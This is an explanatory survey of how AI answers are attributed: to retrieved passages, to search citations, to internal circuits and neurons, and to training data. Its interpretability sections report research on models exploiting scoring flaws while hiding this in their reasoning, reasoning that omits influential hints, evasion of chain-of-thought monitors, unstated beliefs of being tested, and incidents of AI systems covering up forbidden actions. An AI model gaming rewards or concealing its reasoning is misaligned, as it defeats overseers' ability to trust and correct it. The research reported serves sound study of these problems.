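| Change it to "Bonn" | "Bonn" | The answer follows the passage when the two disagree |

Neither result settles how the model originally produced "Berlin", because the altered passage introduces a conflict, and the model may handle conflict differently from agreement.

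Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, treat the low scores as a fault. They argue that a passage that supports the answer still contributes after the model has learned the fact, so the ranking of passages should stay the same. They compared a model's scores for a set of passages before and after training it on some of the information. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 for ContextCite and three similar methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of the disagreement may have come from other changes that the extra training made to the model.

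Cohen-Wang and colleagues had described the same behaviour as unintuitive but correct, because their method measures what the model needed. Both positions are reasonable, since they concern different uses. Someone verifying an answer wants to see the supporting passage even if the model didn't need it, and a low score could hide it. But the score should fall if the aim is to find out whether the passage gave the model any new information. Trinh and colleagues also point out that the usual measures of quality can't reveal the problem, because they too work by removing passages. When they adapted the four methods to label each passage as new or already known to the model, the scores did not separate the two.

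Invented names, which Buchmann and Gurevych used to rule out answers from memory, may also change how well a model reasons. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the known names in documents with fictitious ones, and accuracy fell for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models. It fell further when only about half the names were replaced, probably because the new statements then conflicted with what the models knew about the familiar names. Tests with invented names are therefore an imperfect guide to how a model uses texts about real people.

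The difference between removal and substitution matters when maintaining the system. Suppose Germany moved its capital, and the system's log showed that its earlier "Berlin" answers had relied on "none" of the passages. The substitution results suggest that editing the passage would probably work, but a maintainer reading the log might conclude that the answer came from memory and that the edit would be useless.

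## AI search engines: whether readers can and do check the sources

The "transparent contract" in the Stanford post rests on the assumption that people will read and judge the retrieved passages. AI search engines are the largest test of that assumption so far. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites company figures showing that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its ordinary search results, reach more than two billion people.

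For most everyday searches, it matters only whether a cited page supports the answer, not whether the model used it. But readers can rely on cited answers only if the cited pages usually support them and people open those pages often enough to notice when they don't.

### Citation recall and precision

In 2023, the Stanford researchers Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four early AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes how crowdworkers rated each answer for fluency and usefulness and compared its statements with the cited pages. The comparison produced two scores:

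$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose an engine gives this invented answer about Berlin:

| Statement | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| "Berlin is the capital of Germany." | 1 and 2 | Both state it |
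| "Parliament moved there from Bonn in 1999." | 3 | A guide to the city's night life |
| "The city has twelve boroughs." | None | |

The citations fully support only one of the three statements, so recall is 33 percent. Two of the three citations support their statement, so precision is 67 percent. Neither score measures whether the statements are true, although all three are.

Across the four engines, recall averaged 51.5 percent and precision 74.5 percent, so on average about a quarter of citations didn't support their sentences. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. With only four engines, other differences between them could easily explain this pattern, but it gives no reason to think that people can recognize a badly sourced answer by its tone.

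### Audits of news answers

AI search tools sometimes give links that don't work, so readers can't use them to check the answer. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The Decoder reported that the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. The tools rarely declined to answer. According to Search Engine Land, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links.

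The 60 percent error rate is for finding an article from an excerpt, which is an unusual request, and not for ordinary questions. The broken links are more worrying, because a tool that generates a fake address when asked to find an article may also do so for other requests.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used more typical questions in a study published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31 percent of answers, and a significant problem of some kind in 45 percent. One bad attribution is enough to put a long answer in the 31 percent, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the Stanford study, which are percentages of statements.

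### The 2026 audit of AI Overviews

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and received an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. Google showed overviews for 65 percent of searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of other searches. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

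| Label | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague support | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Sources conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Contradicted | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page explains that it only loops around it) | 2.7% |
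| Not mentioned | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11 percent, which Xu and colleagues report as the unsupported share. That figure is probably too high, because their program did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. More than half of the contradicted or unmentioned claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the share would fall to 5.3 percent. Weather searches caused another problem, because the forecast had often changed by the time the program saved the page.

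Google has objected to an earlier test, which the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times, because an AI graded it. In that test, overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had changed the underlying model (The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*). A Google spokesperson also complained, in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that the questions contained errors and didn't reflect what people search for.

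These objections are weaker against the newer audit. Xu and colleagues had people recheck 100 of the model's verdicts. The checkers confirmed 98 and found the other two too favorable to Google. The audit also used real searches, although trending searches are an unusual sample and just over half of these were about sports.

Some of the increase from 51.5 percent support in 2023 to 89 percent in 2026 is surely progress, but the two studies also used different standards. Liu, Zhang and Liang required a statement's own citations to support it in full, while Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even vaguely. Under the looser standard, the sentence about parliament in the Berlin example would pass if page 1 mentioned the move, even though the link beside the sentence leads to the night-life guide.

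The overviews' sources scored higher on a credibility index than the ordinary results for the same searches (0.73 against 0.65, where 1 is best). But the credibility of an overview's sources had almost no correlation with whether they supported its claims, so a reader who recognizes a respectable newspaper among the links learns little about whether it printed the claim.

Even readers who open a cited page may not be able to tell whether it is reliable. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes an audit of four AI search engines on 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16 percent of the engines' distinct sources as AI-generated, though such programs make mistakes. An AI-generated page can fully match an answer and still be poor evidence for it.

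### Answers grounded in a textbook

Web search gives a model many pages to draw on, so it is hard to tell what the model added from memory. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Sovrano and Bacchelli, 2026) instead used one textbook at a time. The study took 90 popular programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, 30 for each of three textbooks, on Java, Python and the less common language Pharo. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, answered the questions with and without passages from the relevant book. When given passages, the models were also told to give a page reference for every statement.

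Their measure, source adherence, is the share of an answer's clauses that closely match some clause in the textbook. A program turns each clause into a vector and counts two clauses as a match when the similarity between their vectors exceeds 0.7.

Without retrieval, median adherence was 0 percent. With ordinary retrieval, it ranged from 22 percent for GPT-4o to 40 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. Even without retrieval, the models generally answered these well-known questions correctly, but not the way the book did. A clause can also follow from the textbook without resembling any sentence in it, so the 60 to 78 percent that didn't adhere with ordinary retrieval was not all made up.

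Some of the content in the answers certainly came from outside the book. When asked how to read a Pharo file with a particular text encoding, GPT-4o recommended a component called `UTF8TextConverter`, which the book never mentions. Such additions were especially common in examples.

Sovrano and Bacchelli suspected that the models were filling gaps that the search had left. A good explanation of "What is dependency injection?" also has to explain what a dependency is, but an ordinary retriever looks only for passages about the question as asked. The model then supplies the background from parametric memory. Their method, chain-of-illocution prompting, changes what the retriever looks for:

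1. Beforehand, a language model reads the textbook and writes questions that its paragraphs answer (more than 40,000 for the Java book).
2. When a user asks something, the system picks up to five related questions for which it can find passages. For dependency injection, one of them is "What is the Dependency Inversion Principle?"
3. The answering model receives the user's question, the extra questions and the passages for all of them.

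This did not require training the answering model. Adherence rose by about a third on average, and Llama 3 8B improved most, from 33 to 55 percent. GPT-4o's gain was too small to be statistically significant. So the missing background explains part of the problem, but even in the best result, almost half the clauses had no close match.

Closer adherence to the retrieved passages doesn't always help the user. In one case the retriever missed the Pharo book's brief reference to `yourself`, and the smaller models, which kept closer to the passages, wrongly answered that `yourself` did not exist. Larger models usually avoided the mistake by using information from their training. A teacher who needs answers to stay within the course book may accept such errors, but a programmer with a deadline probably won't.

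### What Google's links are

Readers might reasonably take the links in an AI Overview as a list of where the answer came from. Google describes them differently. In November 2026 it published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which explains how it chooses links. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the main steps:

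1. Google takes the ranked results for the search, checks that they are relevant, and gives the model snippets from them as a basis for the overview.
2. The model may run related searches to cover other parts of the question.
3. The model writes the response from the results it found, and "then cites and links to the pages that support the information".
4. Google decides which supporting links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

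Google calls the linking in step 3 "corroboration", which is close to what Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. Google's wording has been consistent. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), it promised links to web content that "supports the information presented". Its guide for website owners, *AI features and your website*, says the models "identify more supporting web pages" while generating a response.

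Each link is therefore a page that Google found to support the answer, not necessarily one the model used to write it. Many linked pages probably are sources too, since the model writes from search results and the links come from the same index. But nothing in the description requires the model to have read a linked page before it wrote the sentence, and step 4 can remove a page that the model relied on heavily. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), drawing on audits of several AI search engines, similarly warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval.

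The related searches may also explain why, on average, about 30 percent of the websites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Xu and colleagues, who reported this result and found it troubling, inferred that Google selects sources for overviews by a separate mechanism. But extra searches would bring in other websites even if Google ranked the results of each search in its usual way. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the page doesn't show the related searches.

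Google also checks responses before showing them and continually evaluates the feature. The November document explains what site owners can do if Google misattributes their content. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises users to click the supporting links and check anything important in more than one place.

### Whether people look

Readers rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to results pages without a summary.

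Pew's comparison doesn't prove that the summaries reduce clicking, because people who see summaries may be asking questions that need less reading. Agarwal and Sen's randomized field experiment, which Xu and colleagues cite, is better evidence. In it, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and increased searches that ended without any click by 33 percent. Users did not report being more satisfied.

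Google says that people who click from a page with an overview are more likely to spend time on the site they reach, but its guide includes no figures. Even if this is true, most answers could still go unchecked. If Pew's rate still applied, readers would visit a cited page about ten times for every 1,000 overviews. In the 2026 audit, roughly 580 of every 1,000 overviews had at least one claim that the program could not match to a cited page.

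Readers often have good reason not to click on a source. Someone who wants last night's score gains little from checking it, and someone who half remembers an answer may need only a reminder. Click counts also overstate how often people check, because people open pages to read more or to buy something. None of these studies shows how often people check when a mistake could cause serious harm, such as before changing a medicine dose.

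Citations can increase trust even when nobody reads them. According to earlier research summarized in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an answer with more citations seems more credible whether or not the citations support it. The median AI Overview cites eight pages.

People also do not seem to notice when an answer stays close to its source. Sovrano and Bacchelli asked 165 people with programming experience to rate answers written without retrieval, with ordinary retrieval and with their own method. Satisfaction and perceived correctness hardly differed among the three. The researchers had removed the page references and supplied a correct answer for comparison, so participants could judge whether an explanation was right but could not see which one followed the textbook. The ratings suggest that a system's popularity does not indicate whether its answers are traceable.

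Checking an overview thoroughly is also a lot of work. The average overview in the 2026 audit contained 13 claims. Some links jump straight to the relevant passage, so a reader can quickly confirm a supported claim, and one page is enough to reveal a contradiction. But the most common failure was a claim that none of the pages mentioned, and a reader has to go through all eight to establish that.

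## Circuit tracing and OLMoTrace: explaining an end-to-end model after training

An end-to-end model that answers from parametric memory gives the reader no sources to check. To explain its answer, researchers can trace the computation inside the network, read any reasoning the model wrote, or search the training data for text that may have shaped the answer. Tracing can reveal intermediate steps that no retrieved passage would show, but so far it has worked on only a minority of the prompts researchers have tried.

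### A readable stand-in for the network

A language model has layers of neurons, where each neuron computes a single number, and attention layers, which move information from one token to another. Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. To address this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the neuron layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The second network has 30 million units called features, and only a few of them are active at a time. A researcher labels a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at texts that activate it.

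For a particular prompt, the method, called circuit tracing, works as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns and the output of every neuron layer.
2. Replace the neurons with features, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
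4. Remove the minor connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Change the activity of these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

If $y$ is the output of one of the original neuron layers at one token, the replacement has the form

$$y = \sum_i a_i d_i + e$$

where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is the vector it adds at full strength 1, and $e$ is the error term. Including $e$ makes the stand-in match the original exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret $e$. A large error term therefore means that much of the computation remains unexplained.

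The contributions in the graph sum to a total, like the token similarities in ColBERT's score. But ColBERT ranks passages by its total, whereas Claude doesn't compute its answer with the graph's features. The graph describes the stand-in model, and only experiments on Claude can show whether it describes Claude too.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a similar sentence.

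In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital", because it makes the model more likely to output the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

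Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Claude itself:

| Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" becomes less active, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" becomes less active, while "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

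They took the California features from a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. The swap resembles the substitution tests on retrieved passages, in which an experimenter changes "Berlin" to "Bonn", but the altered fact is a step inside the model and does not appear in the prompt. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state also worked, though some of these swaps required a stronger intervention.

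This is good evidence that Claude used an intermediate step about Texas, although nobody designed it to do so. ModularQA, which was built to split questions, could have printed similar steps as two sub-questions, one about the state and one about its capital.

The labels still depend on human judgment, as in Wentworth's argument about causal diagrams. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with Dallas. To avoid fitting the labels to the results, Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured the interventions' effects.

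### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own rough estimate of how often they were satisfied, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The examples they published are successes, and they acknowledge that even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

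Some of the gaps come from the method's design. It copies the attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it. The stand-in may also reach the same result as the original model through different computations, which Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Some of their interventions can't detect this because they hold activity in the earlier layers at the values the graph implies, which guarantees agreement in those layers. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

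Changes in the output also need careful interpretation, because the researchers suppress a group of features by pushing its activity to a negative multiple of the original value, which goes further than switching it off. One experiment used a model deliberately trained to favour known flaws in the automatic scoring used during training. One flaw rewarded chocolate in recipes, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. In the graph, the answer came mainly from a general habit of mentioning chocolate around food, and features representing the scoring flaws contributed only weakly. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". The experiment shows that the weak pathway could change the answer, but not how much it contributed to the original one.

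Failing to find a mechanism is even harder to interpret. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the line began. Suppressing them led the model to end the line with "habit" instead, which suggests it had planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the stand-in may have lacked the right features. For the same reason, they warn that a failure to find dangerous reasoning would give little assurance that a model is safe.

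Researchers can now try the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that generates attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organizations. The graphs still take practice to read, and Lindsey and colleagues found raw graphs of little use until they built an interactive viewer.

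### What written reasoning leaves out

Reading a model's written reasoning takes far less effort than tracing its computation, but the written reasoning can misrepresent that computation. One of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs showed Claude working backwards from an answer it was supposed to reach and inventing an intermediate value that would lead there, even though its written steps looked like ordinary calculation.

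In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

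In another experiment, the researchers trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Failures are much rarer in some ordinary tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers yes to both, with a confident argument each time, is probably justifying a habit of saying yes. They found patterns of this kind in 13 percent of cases for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test catches only contradictions, so it misses cases where a model answers consistently but leaves out what influenced it.

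A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, argued that written reasoning is more informative when the model can't complete a task without it. This is a good reason to read the reasoning on hard problems, but fewer problems may now require written reasoning. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

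Asking a model what influenced it doesn't work well either, as Zhou and colleagues found when they tested frontier models' reports about user suggestions.

### Reading the original neurons

Circuit tracing uses a stand-in network because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Several studies in 2026 challenged that assumption. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than those built from features learned by sparse autoencoders, a common method. If the original neurons are interpretable, researchers can avoid the error term and the doubts about whether the stand-in computes answers the same way as the original model.

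The strongest statement of this view is Cammarata's October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counted the positive and negative activity of each neuron in the open model Qwen3-32B separately and estimated that roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job. The estimate depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as "one" job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

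A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer evidence from a Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activity predicted from its description, which recovered 73 percent of the lost performance that such a substitution could have restored.

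Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. A neuron's contribution is

$$a \times w$$

where $a$ is its activity for the current token and $w$ is a vector that stays the same for every input. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking program and for a book of the Bible, which seem to have nothing in common. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and the book is the Gospel of John. An automated description of the neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, had missed this.

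To translate the vectors into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change partway through the network affects later output, averaged over many texts. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure depends partly on how well the lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average, and describe an improved version of the lens that mostly discards those positions.

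Shone and Dunlap also examined how models store facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across the network and still be interpretable. This revises the T5 researchers' view that such storage is inexplicable, although knowing what each neuron contributes is only a first step toward explaining an answer.

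The number of neurons is still a serious obstacle. In a short post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The group also found that Goodfire's 92.2 percent figure left out a part of the Qwen model that is always active. With that part included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 percent. Most of these neurons probably do routine work that matters little to any particular question, but someone still has to find the ones that matter.

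### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach is to have a language model describe the network's activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model for this. The first copy, $V$, turns a vector $h$ from inside the original model into a short text. The second, $R$, sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the vector:

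$$h \;\rightarrow\; V(h) \;\rightarrow\; R(V(h)) \approx h$$

Training rewards both copies for reconstructing the vector accurately, so the text has to carry information about the vector, but it doesn't have to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "Texas" means something else. But the texts read as plausible descriptions, and they became more informative during training.

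Plausible descriptions can still be unfaithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without writing this down, so its written reasoning could not have revealed the belief.

Anthropic has since moved much of its interpretability research in this direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic's production monitors already use tools of this kind, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google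 DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The change also reflects new demands on the researchers. Lindsey mentions cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what led the model to act, and a partial answer now may be more useful to them than a complete theory years later.

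### Matching an answer to the training data

None of these methods identifies the text a model learned from. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, searches for it by matching words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public:

1. The program finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data.
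2. It keeps the most distinctive runs.
3. It retrieves training documents that contain them.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation, then highlights the matching words for the user.

The program measures how distinctive a run of tokens is by multiplying the tokens' frequencies. Three tokens that each make up 1 percent of all text give 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Three that each make up 0.001 percent give one in a quadrillion, so the program would rank that run higher. An index prepared in advance lets it search trillions of tokens in a few seconds.

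Suppose OLMo writes "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and OLMoTrace finds those words in a travel guide. The same sentence probably appears in thousands of other training documents, so the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without the guide. It may also have learned the fact from differently worded sentences or from German text, which an exact-match search would miss. The search doesn't use the model's weights, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution against treating the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

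If a model reproduces an unusual paragraph word for word, it probably memorized the paragraph from the matching training document or a copy of it. A match can also help a user see where a phrase occurs and in what context. But a false statement can match a training document just as well as a true one, and a correct answer in new words may match nothing of interest.

### Estimating what training changed

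Influence functions address the causal question that OLMoTrace leaves open. They estimate how the model's answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. Let $f$ be the logarithm of the probability of the answer, and let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on document $z$, which is low when the model predicts the document well. The influence of $z$ on the answer is approximately

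$$-\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a gradient, which lists how quickly a quantity changes as each of the model's weights increases. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the final weights, and so how far those weights would move if one document counted slightly more in the loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and increasing it raises $f$ at a rate of 2 and lowers the loss on the document at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. Because this is positive, training a little more on the document would make the answer more likely.

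For a real model, $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that made the method workable for models with up to 52 billion weights. They still had to compute a gradient for every document they considered. Doing so for the whole training set would take about as much computation as a large part of training, so they searched only a sample or documents that shared words with the question.

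The results show why matching words is a poor substitute for measuring influence. The most influential texts for small models often shared words with the output, but those for larger models were more often related to it in theme, even when the wording was different. A text with the key phrases in the opposite order usually had almost no influence.

These scores estimate the effect of a small change near the finished model. They don't show what would have happened if a developer had removed the document before training began, which would have changed every later step. For a fact as common as the capital of Germany, each document's influence is probably tiny, because so many others contain the same fact. ContextCite has the same problem with duplicate passages.

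### What a retrieved page would add

Suppose the model had completed the Dallas sentence with "Houston". A retrieved page about Texas would show that the answer was wrong, but not whether the model had failed to identify the state or had identified Texas and then recalled the wrong city. An attribution graph might distinguish these cases, since the "Texas" features would be active in the second. But it wouldn't show that Houston was the wrong city, which a person would have to know already or look up.

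The two kinds of explanation also lead to different repairs. If the page is wrong, a maintainer can edit it, but removing a fact from the weights is much less certain to work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. The models' answers suggested that the training had worked, but their internal processes indicated that most of the methods tested had hidden the information instead of removing it. Looking at individual neurons helped show how.

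Circuit tracing and retrieval can also be combined, because the reader in a retrieval system is a neural network. If a system retrieves a page naming Austin and then answers "Austin", the page supports the answer, and a trace could help show whether the model copied the name or reached it through its own knowledge of Texas. Van Dort and Heuss did related work, patching activations to study citations.
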